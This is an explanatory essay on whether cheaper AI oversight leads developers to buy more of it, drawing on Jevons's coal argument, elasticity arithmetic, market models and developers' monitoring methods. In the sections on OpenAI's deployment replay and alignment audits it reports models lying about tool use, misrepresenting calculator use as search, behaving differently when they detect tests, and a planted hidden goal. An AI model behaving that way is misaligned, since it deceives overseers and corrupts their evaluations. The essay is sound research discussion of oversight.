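# Does cheaper AI oversight lead developers to buy more of it?

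## What oversight is and what the Jevons argument requires

AI oversight means checking how an AI system behaves. Developers label a model's outputs during training, evaluate the model before release, and monitor it once people are using it. People did nearly all of this work until about 2022. AI models have since taken over part of it, and the checks they can handle generally cost less than they did when people made them.

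In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that engines that burn less coal for the same work would lead Britain to burn more coal overall. AI has revived his argument. The writer Cal Newport describes its use in the debate over jobs, where some hope that cheaper programming will lead companies to order more software instead of dismissing programmers. Applied to oversight, the argument implies that developers will buy more checks if checks become cheaper. The opposing view is that release dates, legal minimums and reputation determine how much checking a developer does, so a lower price only frees money for something else. Nobody is known to have directly measured how developers respond to cheaper checks.

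### What a developer buys

Training labels are judgments on a model's outputs. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developer uses tens of thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score answers roughly as people would. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that score highly.

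Labelers are mostly contract workers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first found them through the freelance platforms Upwork and Mechanical Turk, and later used workers from the data company Surge AI to compare finished models. Besides the price per label, buyers face delays and discarded work. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks, with a batch of labels each week, and the buyer should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. Vendors are short of labelers, so buyers must book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

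An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer's staff run evaluations before a release, and some developers also bring in an external evaluator, an outside organization that tests their models.

Monitoring begins when the model is in use. The developer supplies most of it itself, running other models or simpler filters over the traffic and having staff review what these flag. Much of the cost is for computing power. The monitoring overhead is the computing power used to monitor a model, as a share of the computing power the model itself uses.

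### How models came to do some of the labeling

The change began with the labels used in training. Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels for harm. They gave a model a conversation, two candidate replies marked A and B, and one of sixteen written principles drawn at random, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. The probabilities the model assigned to the two letters became the label. Labels that a model makes in place of a human are called AI feedback.

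The team produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness this way. It still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and more than 18,000 further human comparisons to evaluate the resulting models. Besides saving money, the team wanted to be able to change the training objective without collecting new labels each time, and it expected that people would eventually need help supervising models more capable than themselves.

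*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) then compared human and AI labels and found that they produced about equally good models for summarization and for helpful and harmless dialogue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. How much the developer loses depends on how far apart those two probabilities are.

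People still do much of the work. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading developers still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage, although AI labels are comparable in academic studies. In evaluation, models can score outputs cheaply, but people still write the tests and establish the right answers. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives one reason to keep paying people. AI labels did better on small budgets, but as the budget grew, human labels caught up on helpfulness, though not on summarization.

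### Coal and engine power

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would not make Britain's coal last longer. Many people in Britain feared that cheap coal would run out, and a common answer was that these improvements would stretch the supply. But steam engines had become ten to fifteen times as efficient in less than a century, and the country was burning more coal than ever. Thomas Savery's early engine had wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and so, in Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Each later improvement brought in users who had previously found steam power too expensive.

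In Jevons's argument, the coal a trade uses is the number of works multiplied by the tons each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gain saves. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal consumption rose tenfold. If both figures are right, iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

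In Jevons's argument, coal is the input and engine power (or smelted iron) is the service. A more efficient engine makes the service cheaper even if the price of coal stays the same, so people naturally use more of the service. Jevons claimed, paradoxically, that they use so much more that coal consumption rises too.

For oversight, the service is the number of outputs checked, and the input is the money or human hours spent checking them. "More oversight" can mean more of either, and one can rise while the other falls. The number of outputs checked is also a rough measure of what a developer wants, which is knowledge of a model's faults. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families supplied about as much information as two independent votes, so a developer could run nine times as many checks and learn perhaps twice as much.

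Jevons did not apply his argument to household fires, which took about a third of the total coal. He expected that coal saved there would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. His argument requires a producer whose sales grow when its costs fall. Oversight fits this a little awkwardly, because a developer sells access to a model, and cheaper checking raises those sales only if the cost of checking was limiting them or if customers will pay for a better-checked model.

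Later research on energy supports some caution about generalizing from steam. The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels, and a rebound above 100 percent is Jevons's paradox. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, reviewed more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre. He judged the paradox more likely for a general-purpose technology early in its spread, such as the steam engine, and less likely for technologies such as home insulation. For household heating and driving in rich countries, he estimated that the direct rebound, meaning extra use of the cheapened service itself, was probably under 30 percent. The total rebound also includes effects on the wider economy. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, found that a few recent studies put this total near 100 percent, while others disagree.

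### Elasticity and the two conditions

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. Strictly, the number is negative because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but economists often drop the sign. People who argue about Jevons and oversight can easily confuse two thresholds on this scale.

The quantity condition is met when elasticity is above zero, so that a lower price raises the amount of oversight developers buy. The spending condition requires an elasticity above one, so that a lower price also raises total spending on oversight, and only this condition gives the full Jevons effect. OpenStax's *Elasticity and Pricing* explains the same threshold with the example of a band setting its ticket price. A price cut brings in more money only if ticket sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls. Jevons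 compared coal to taxes and tolls, which a government can sometimes lower and still collect more revenue.

Suppose a developer checks 100,000 outputs at a dollar each, and the price then falls tenfold, to ten cents.

| Elasticity | Outputs checked | Spending | Quantity, times the old level | Spending, times the old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 316,000 | $31,600 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
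| 1 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3,160,000 | $316,000 | 32 | 3.2 |

The calculations in the table hold elasticity constant as the price falls. A price fall by a factor of *k* then multiplies quantity by *k* to the power of the elasticity, and multiplies spending by that same figure divided by *k*. The elasticity is an exponent because the changes compound. A tenfold fall in price amounts to about 229 successive falls of one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, each of these raises quantity by half a percent, so together they slightly more than triple it.

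People are most likely to misunderstand each other about the row for 0.5, because the head of safety sees three times as many checks while the finance director sees the budget shrink by two thirds. The company expected to save $90,000 and saved $68,400. Energy economists would call this a rebound of 24 percent, which is too small to be a Jevons paradox. But three times as many checks is still a large effect for someone who cares how many outputs get checked.

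Human hours need to be counted separately from the amount of checking, because they can rise or fall as checking expands. If models check ten times as many outputs and pass the same share on to staff, the staff have ten times as many to read, but human hours fall if the models pass on hardly anything. Price elasticity does not determine which happens.

Hill points out that the relevant price is the total cost of a usable evaluation, including gathering the evidence, writing the criteria and handling exceptions. Suppose a check costs a dollar, with 60 cents going to the model's judgment and 40 cents to everything else. If the price of the judgment falls tenfold, the whole check still costs 46 cents. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer then buys about 1.5 times as many checks, compared with the 3.2 times that the table shows for a tenfold fall in the full price. A researcher who looked only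 at the price of the judgment would greatly underestimate how responsive demand for oversight is to price.

### Why a rise in testing does not settle the question

A demand curve shows how much a buyer would buy at each price if everything else stayed the same. When the price falls, the buyer moves along the curve, and elasticity describes only that movement. A demand shift is a change in how much oversight a firm wants at the same price. This might happen because its new model could do more damage than the last one, because it has far more users, or because a legislature has passed a law.

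A response to price and a shift in demand can look the same in a company's records. Suppose a developer's checks cost a tenth of what they did three years ago and it now runs ten times as many. A price elasticity of one would explain this. So would an elasticity of zero if the developer has ten times the users and checks the same share of their traffic, or an elasticity of 0.5 combined with a 3.2-fold shift in demand. The observed growth is the product of the two effects, so we can't work out either one from the growth alone. Similarly, if the number of checks hasn't changed, a fall in demand may have offset a real response to price.

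Jevons's Scottish example doesn't separate the effect of efficiency from other growth in demand. Ironmasters used less coal per ton of iron, but Britain was also building its railways in those decades and would have wanted far more iron even at the old price. The labels in *Constitutional AI* are a smaller example of the same problem. Bai and colleagues made one AI comparison for each prompt in their set, so the supply of prompts fixed the total. The AI comparisons outnumber the human ones, but this doesn't show that cheaper labels led the developers to use more of them.

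The obstacles Sorrell lists for energy apply fairly directly to oversight. Researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on an economy or observe how much people would have consumed without the improvement in efficiency. High consumption may also lead to greater efficiency, rather than result from it. This seems especially likely with oversight, because a developer that already wants a lot of testing has the most to gain from automating it. Sorrell's later article, *Jevons' Paradox revisited* (2009), calls the paradox "extremely difficult to test empirically." Better evidence would come from a period when the price of oversight changed and little else did, or from a company where one kind of check became cheap and a similar kind did not.

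*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), which models spending on AI computing, also finds that total spending rises only when elasticity exceeds one. When cheap computing leads firms to redesign their software to use more of it, the paper describes the extra demand as a shift of the demand curve, but its own formula counts that demand as part of elasticity. The formula's treatment seems better, because the price caused the redesign. Similarly, a developer that rebuilds its testing around AI judges because they are inexpensive has moved along its demand curve, if slowly, while one that does so after a serious accident has had a demand shift.

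### The two positions

On the Jevons view, developers check less than they would like to because checking is expensive. They look at a sample, run the tests they can afford and leave the rest unchecked. Hill comes closest to a formal statement, though he writes about organizations in general. He hypothesizes that organizations will consume more evaluation in total if the cost and delay of machine evaluation fall far enough, if there are many checks that people wanted but could not justify paying for, and if other costs do not dominate. A firm that used to sample a tenth of its transactions could examine all of them, or judge a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. Hill leaves the hypothesis for others to test. It concerns the quantity of evaluation, so any elasticity above zero is enough in principle, though with a very small one the increase would hardly matter. Someone who also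 expects the lower price to make oversight budgets grow needs an elasticity above one, and has to explain why demand for checking would respond so strongly to price.

On the opposing view, price seldom limits how much oversight a developer buys. The release window, the time between having a testable model and its planned release, limits how many tests the company can run and how many results it can read. A law or a written company policy may also impose a binding minimum, a required amount of oversight that exceeds what the firm would otherwise choose, and the firm then does only what is required. Reputation could have a similar effect if customers expect a developer to test about as much as its rivals do. In these cases elasticity is close to zero. As in the first row of the table, the developer buys the same checks for a tenth of the money and can spend the rest on computing power, salaries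 or new products. Someone who holds this view can still accept that oversight will grow, even by a lot, but would expect the growth to come from demand shifts, such as a stricter law or a bad accident, that would have increased oversight at the old price too.

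## The case that cheaper oversight means more of it

Developers who argue for something like the Jevons view usually talk about capacity rather than price. Staff and contract workers can read a limited number of outputs, and a company cannot hire them as fast as its models' traffic grows, so people working alone would check a shrinking share of what the models write. A developer that uses models as checkers can add checks by adding computing power, and the checkers improve as the models do.

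Bai and colleagues called this "scaling supervision" in *Constitutional AI*. They hoped to train well-behaved systems with "a smaller quantity of higher quality human supervision," so that people could focus on a few clear principles while a model applied them case by case. They said this would require the supervising model to become more capable as the model it supervises does, and to stay aligned with what its developers want. They also warned that automation could obscure how decisions are made.

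OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) makes a more recent version of this argument. OpenAI relies on monitoring, alignment training and security measures. It expects models "to soon drive most security work," and thinks this will let all three safeguards "scale with model capability."

Both companies argue that oversight *can* grow, which leaves open whether a company will choose to buy more of it. Neither mentions elasticity or predicts that a lower price will increase its oversight budget. Bai and colleagues even expected to need less human supervision.

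Still, a shortage of reviewers works much like a high price. If a developer has already hired every qualified chemist it can find, one more expert check would be extremely expensive or impossible to get. Once a model can do that check, the price of the next one falls sharply, even if the average price barely moves. So the capacity argument becomes a Jevons argument if developers already wanted checks that they couldn't staff.

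### How much safety data a firm would buy

A firm that can afford more checking will buy more only if it gains something from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers. A chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. To make such accidents rarer, the agency can pay for safety training data, such as human labels, AI feedback or the results of deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers.

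Leave the provider aside for a moment. The agency chooses the number of data points, *n*, that minimizes the sum of its accident cost and its data cost:

*Ab*/*n*^β + λ*n*

λ is the price of one data point. The exponent β, always positive, sets how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. The penalty *b* is the amount accidents add to the cost of serving customers when the chatbot has had almost no safety training, and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit depends on that cost. *A* grows with the size of the market, so it can represent the stakes.

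One more data point lowers the accident cost by about β*Ab*/*n*^(β+1). The agency keeps buying as long as this saving exceeds λ, and stops when the two are equal. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The price elasticity of demand is therefore 1/(1+β), which is between zero and one because β is positive. In this market, a lower price always increases the amount of oversight developers buy but reduces their total spending on it.

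If β = 0.5 and *Ab* = $2 million, at a dollar per data point the agency buys 10,000 points for $10,000 and still loses $20,000 to accidents. If the price falls to ten cents, it buys about 46,400 points, 4.6 times as many, for $4,640, and its accident losses drop to about $9,280. It stops there because the next point would reduce its accident losses by less than ten cents.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the effect of a tenfold price fall at other values. The last column gives the growth in stakes that would hold spending at its old level.

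| β | Elasticity | Quantity, times the old level | Spending, times the old level | Growth in stakes that keeps spending level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 10 times |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 100 times |

When β is small, accidents decline slowly as the agency buys data, so it always has many left to prevent and responds strongly to a lower price. The agency has little reason to buy more when β is large, because the first batches of data prevent most accidents. At β = 0.5, the stakes must grow about 3.2 times for spending to stay the same. A market 3.2 times as large would be enough, but that would be a shift in demand rather than a response to price.

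Someone who expects the full Jevons effect has to reject part of Tsoy's formula. Elasticity exceeds one only if, after the firm doubles its checks, the next check is still worth more than half of what the next check was worth before. In Tsoy's formula it is always worth less than half (35 percent at β = 0.5). We should expect something like this eventually, because if more than half the value remained after every doubling, the total value of checking would grow without limit, and a firm can't save more than its accidents cost it. But the value could fall more slowly over some range, which might be the range developers are in now.

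Tsoy also leaves out the mechanism Jevons relied on, in which ironmasters burned more coal because more people bought iron when it became cheaper. Tsoy assumes that accidents are a small part of a firm's costs and calculates *A* from the sales the firm would make with a perfectly trained chatbot, so cheaper safety data has no effect on *A*. In a business where customers stay away because the product is unreliable, such as automated medical advice, cheaper checking might enlarge the market and so raise *A*. That would make demand for checking more responsive to price than the formula allows, possibly raising its elasticity above one.

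### When the provider buys more and its customers buy less

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic correspond to Tsoy's provider, which can also pay for safety data. The provider's data helps every firm, but it suits each firm's business less well than data the firm collects itself. Tsoy represents this poorer fit with a second exponent, ρ, between zero and one. If ρ is 0.5, a million of the provider's data points are worth a thousand of the firm's own.

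Each firm aims for the total given by the formula above and buys whatever the provider's data doesn't cover. If the target is 10,000 points and the provider has collected a million, worth 1,000 to each firm, each firm buys the other 9,000. If the price of data then halves for the provider alone, the provider collects four million points, worth 2,000 to each firm, and each firm cuts its own purchases to 8,000. The total is still 10,000, so the chatbots are as safe as before.

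The elasticity of the provider's own demand is 1/(1−ρ), which is always above one. In the example it equals two, so the provider's spending doubles when its price halves. Anyone who looked only at the provider's accounts would find a full Jevons effect.

This happens because the provider earns its money from fees that the firms negotiate for using the language model, and they will pay more for a model that saves them from buying data themselves. As long as the firms still buy some data, the provider profits from replacing their purchases, not from preventing more accidents. In the example, the provider's price would have to fall tenfold before its data covered the whole target. The firms would then buy no data, and only a further price cut would raise the total.

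It also matters whose price falls, since AI feedback is available to the firms as well as the provider. If data becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, the provider collects no more than before, because its choice depends on the ratio between its price and the firms' price, which stays the same. The firms' target rises 4.6 times, and they buy the entire increase. To judge a developer's total effect on safety, we therefore need to know what its customers do too, since a bank that builds on a well-tested model may decide to test less.

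Tsoy's results apply imperfectly to oversight. They concern training data, which makes a model safer directly, whereas an evaluation only reveals a fault that somebody must then fix. They cover everyday errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, and exclude catastrophic risks. A single disaster could bankrupt a developer or do much greater harm, and nobody has shown that the chance of one falls along the same smooth curve. Tsoy also assumes identical firms and one provider, and a legal minimum makes a difference only when it exceeds the firms' own target. The elasticity below one follows from the curve Tsoy chose, not from records of what firms bought.

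### Where cheap checks have spread

*Constitutional AI* is the oldest of the cases that might support the Jevons view. Anthropic had previously hired people to write provocative prompts and choose between a model's answers to them. For the 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts that people had written and had a model write another 140,335, more than quadrupling the supply. A model criticized and revised its answer to each prompt four times, producing over 730,000 critiques. A model then made the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness.

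Anthropic probably would not have paid people to write 730,000 critiques, so the critiques look like work that was worth doing only at a model's price. The AI comparisons are weaker evidence that cheaper oversight leads to more of it. The team's benchmark was a set of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons, so 182,831 AI comparisons were not obviously an increase. The team also left out human labels for harm to show that the method worked without them, so its use of AI labels was not an ordinary purchasing decision.

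OpenAI's replay of past conversations is a better case, because the company added it to its existing tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They remove identifying details from recent ChatGPT traffic, draw messages at random, and keep each conversation up to that point. An unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and AI graders count the known kinds, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast from the replay.

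Before this, OpenAI relied partly on Challenging Prompts, a collection of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues could compare these only on disallowed content, such as sexual material. The replay tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including deceptive actions, across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A person spending one minute on each would need about eleven years of full-time work. The team also replayed 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI employees had used AI agents, with another model imitating the files and web services the agents would have used.

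When OpenAI announced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), it explained that it can improve coverage by simulating more traffic instead of having people build more tests. It also expects to give the replay a larger role in development as the replay becomes easier to run. This is about as close as any developer has come to describing how its demand for oversight depends on the cost.

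But the figure of 1.3 million overstates how much pre-release checking grew. Three of the four models in the study were already public when the team simulated their release. OpenAI has used the method's findings in some decisions about new models, but the study was mainly a test of the method.

The additional checks produced some knowledge. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. But across all 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than a naive forecast that nothing would change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. This was 21 times as common as predicted. The team traced most of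 the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which more replays would not fix.

Outside evaluators have gained less from the method. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share private conversations with them. When the company's researchers used 100,000 public conversations instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. So outside evaluators can run the check cheaply, but less accurately than developers can.

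AI agents can also do parts of alignment audits, which are open-ended searches for bad tendencies in a model that used to take up researchers' time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) built three such agents and tested them on models with planted faults. The agents uncovered a hidden goal, wrote new behavioral evaluations and found worrying behavior. Anthropic was already using them to help audit Claude.

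OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists adversarial auditing, fixed tests and monitoring as three ways the company measures alignment. It also lists the replay method, which OpenAI said in June it had just started using. Auditing and replay both now seem to be routine. But agents can take over audits without developers running more of them, and a Jevons effect would require audits per model to have become more numerous or deeper since agents began doing them.

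### Lower prices or greater risk

Models became more dangerous in the same years that checks done by AI became available, and either change could explain the growth in checking, but the two should leave somewhat different patterns. If price is the main cause, new checks should appear wherever models can do the checking well, including for minor faults. If risk is the main cause, new checks should concentrate on the most capable models and the gravest dangers, and developers should also buy more of the checks that are still expensive.

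The replay of conversations fits the price pattern fairly well, because oversight grew where checking was cheap rather than where a failure would do the most harm. OpenAI uses replay to find ordinary faults in everyday chat and does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. For rare and severe failures, the company still depends on adversarial tests, which take more manual effort.

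But the method also has an advantage unrelated to price, which is its realism. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. This is a common concern with tests used across the industry, although many of OpenAI's own older tests avoid it by drawing on real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model recognized almost all of the examples from traditional evaluations made up mainly of synthetic tasks. It classified only 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent of real conversations it classified that way. A developer might pay for that realism even if the method cost much more, but probably not if it had to pay people to read a million conversations.

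OpenAI based the safeguards it announced in August on risk. It required expanded monitoring only for models above a certain capability level, then tightened the rules for Astra, an unreleased model that it suspected of dangerous hacking ability. It accepted high costs and research delays, which a developer that wanted only cheap checks would have avoided. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company described the changes as bringing safety and security "up to model capabilities." In another case, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on incidents involving a model that works unattended for long periods. Cheap AI monitors probably made the August expansion practical, but OpenAI did not give them as the reason for it.

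Price and risk can also work together. We cannot separate their effects by counting checks, but Tsoy's formula suggests that spending figures might help. The quantity depends on *A*/λ, the stakes divided by the price, so tripling the stakes has the same effect on the amount of data as cutting the price to a third. But higher stakes raise spending, while a lower price reduces it. If a developer's spending held steady while the price fell tenfold, then at β = 0.5 we could infer that the stakes had grown about 3.2 times. That inference holds only if elasticity is below one, because at one the lower price alone would keep spending steady.

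## The case that dates, rules and reputation set the amount

Tsoy's formula gives the amount of checking a firm would buy if it could buy any amount it liked. Many people who test models for a living don't have that freedom. They work to a release date with whatever access the developer allows, and a cheaper test doesn't change the date or the access.

### Testing by permission

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the external evaluator METR, expressed this view in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers complained that developers were giving them less time with each model, and that several testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit. Tests hard enough to measure the newest models were also becoming very expensive. Chan thinks all of this is "downstream" of companies giving outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily,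 so testers "have to stay on their good side."

In this argument, evaluators have little bargaining power. An evaluator that wants another week or a higher cap can only ask. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can walk away, but then it tests nothing and may not be invited back. So it fits its work into what the developer offers. Cheaper tests don't help it much, because it already hits the cap before running everything it wants to.

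Governments can be in the same position. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release if developers agree to share them. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share them, then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, a developer that wanted British testing had to consider whether it would anger its own government, and the price of the tests hardly mattered. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the American government's new cybersecurity tests are also voluntary.

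Chan's explanation seems weaker for the cost of tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. A legal right to test models would not make the flaws cheaper. If their price fell, EquiStamp could presumably build a larger benchmark, as the Jevons view predicts.

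The argument also covers only outsiders. A developer's own staff already have the model, but they need computing power, which managers ration. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Jan Leike's statement on resigning that year as a leader of OpenAI's alignment research. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His complaint resembles Chan's but has a very different implication for elasticity, because a team with a fixed allowance of computing power can run twice as many tests if each one needs half as much. That is an elasticity of one, so a fixed budget is not evidence that the amount of testing is fixed.

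### A legal minimum

A law can set the amount of oversight by requiring more than a firm would choose. Left to itself, a firm may well choose little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

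Proposition 6.1 in Tsoy's paper describes how firms that build chatbots respond to a legal minimum on safety. The regulator limits the probability of accidents, which in the market he models amounts to requiring a certain number of safety data points. A firm that would otherwise buy fewer buys just enough to comply, because each further point costs more than it saves in accidents. The law has no effect on a firm that would buy at least that many anyway.

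Suppose β is 0.5, where β is the exponent that sets how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. If each unit costs $100, the firm would choose to buy 100, but the law requires 300.

| Price per unit | Free choice | Units bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 300 | $30,000 |
| $50 | 159 | 300 | $15,000 |
| $19.25 | 300 | 300 | $5,775 |
| $10 | 464 | 464 | $4,640 |

The price has to fall to about a fifth of its old level before the firm buys more than the minimum. Until then, the firm saves the whole difference. In general, the price must fall by a factor equal to the ratio of the minimum to the amount the firm would freely choose, raised to the power 1+β. Here that is 3 to the power 1.5, or about 5.2. The factor would be 9 if β were 1, and a little more than 3 if β were 0.1.

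Below $19.25, the firm behaves as if the law did not exist. At $10 it buys 55 percent more than the law requires, while a firm without a legal minimum would have bought 4.6 times its original amount. The elasticity was zero for most of the fall in price and 0.67 for the rest. A researcher who saw only the first and last rows of the table would calculate an elasticity of about 0.19, which would be a poor guide to how the firm responds to a further price cut.

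A legal minimum is therefore weaker support for the opposing view than it first appears. In Tsoy's formula, a large enough fall in price always leads firms to buy more than the minimum, unless legislators raise the minimum. Price can also matter when the rules are too strict, since Tsoy notes that firms may then refuse to use the model, or its provider may leave the market. A firm that gives up its chatbot buys no safety data for it, so a lower price that keeps the firm in business raises its purchases from nothing to the legal minimum.

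A law's effect also depends on which company it covers. Under Tsoy's Proposition 6.2, if a law makes the provider collect more data, the firms buy less of their own, just as they do when data becomes cheaper for the provider alone. The chatbots therefore have as many accidents as before. A minimum for the provider makes the chatbots safer only once the provider's data is worth more than the firms' whole target.

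*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic result about a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. If the law sets a weak minimum for the specialist's product, the developer can cut its own safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference, which it could not do without the law. Tsoy finds no such effect. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and leaving out competition among specialists and bargaining over fees. His version seems closer to the situation of a large developer with many competing customers. But both results are theoretical, and if Laufer and colleagues are right, a minimum that raises a specialist's effort could also lower the developer's.

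### A fixed number of days

Time limits work differently. Suppose an evaluator has a model for ten days, can run eight tests at once, and needs two days for each test. It can complete five rounds of eight, or 40 tests. If the fee for each test halves, it still completes 40, at half the total cost. If each test takes one day instead of two, it can complete 80. But if the developer responds by cutting the release window to five days, the evaluator is back to 40.

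The limit on simultaneous tests matters as much as the number of days, so outside testers have trouble when they must share a connection. The time people need to read the results matters just as much. If staff can read only four results a day, they will get through 40 in ten days, even if the machines finish 80.

Under a legal minimum, a falling price has no effect until it is low enough that developers want more oversight than the law requires. A falling price does increase oversight under a time limit, but only until the available time is used up. If there is time for 40 tests, an evaluator that would run 30 at today's fee will run more as the fee falls, up to 40. So if the price of oversight keeps falling, time limits should become more important and legal minimums less so.

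An economist might object that ten days is a choice, since the developer could wait longer. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $5 million in lost sales and each test costs $5,000. Eight more tests would take two more days, so they would cost $10 million in delay and $40,000 in fees, or $1,255,000 per test. Halving the fee would reduce the cost per test by only 0.2 percent, while halving the length of a test would reduce it by about half. The developer might therefore be quite sensitive to the full cost of testing and still almost ignore the fee.

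This complicates the disagreement, because AI checkers often save time as well as money. Hill's version of the Jevons argument covers both the cost and the delay of an evaluation, so he would count a faster test as a cheaper one, and a rise from 40 tests to 80 as a response to price. Someone on the other side would say that the fee had nothing to do with the rise. They could agree on every fact about that release and still disagree about whether price explains it. But they should make different predictions about the next release, since the opposing view expects the developer to use the saved time to release sooner.

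The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes two earlier models of such competition. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

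In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether faster progress in safety would persuade companies to slow down. Two firms each choose how fast to develop their models, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm's profits rise with its own model's capabilities and fall with its rival's. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable model exceeds the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

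If the risk is low, racing at full speed is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, and the firms can't sustain a joint pause. If the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety progress widens the range in which firms can pace themselves. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop models.

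The result is odd at first sight, because the firms would often earn more by pacing together. Starting level with each other at the safety threshold, both do better by pacing when

λ ≥ (1−*g*)(α−β)

λ is the risk of disaster from racing, as a constant rate, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed. α is how strongly a firm's profits respond to its own capabilities, and β is how strongly they respond to its rival's. As *g* approaches one, the right-hand side approaches zero, so almost any risk makes joint pacing more profitable than racing. Each firm may still race because it expects the other to. The problem gets worse if the firms can hide their newest models for a while, since a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

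In Fudenberg and Koh's game, safety progress arrives without firms buying it, so the game can't show how much more oversight firms would buy if it were cheaper. Their result does suggest that better and faster checking alone would not make a developer keep a ten-day window when it could manage with five.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in 2026, describes something similar. He complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

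Release dates can change. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI did so because of a bad result, not a change in the price of testing, so the episode fits the opposing view reasonably well. A developer can also keep its schedule and still do more checking if it finds something alarming enough.

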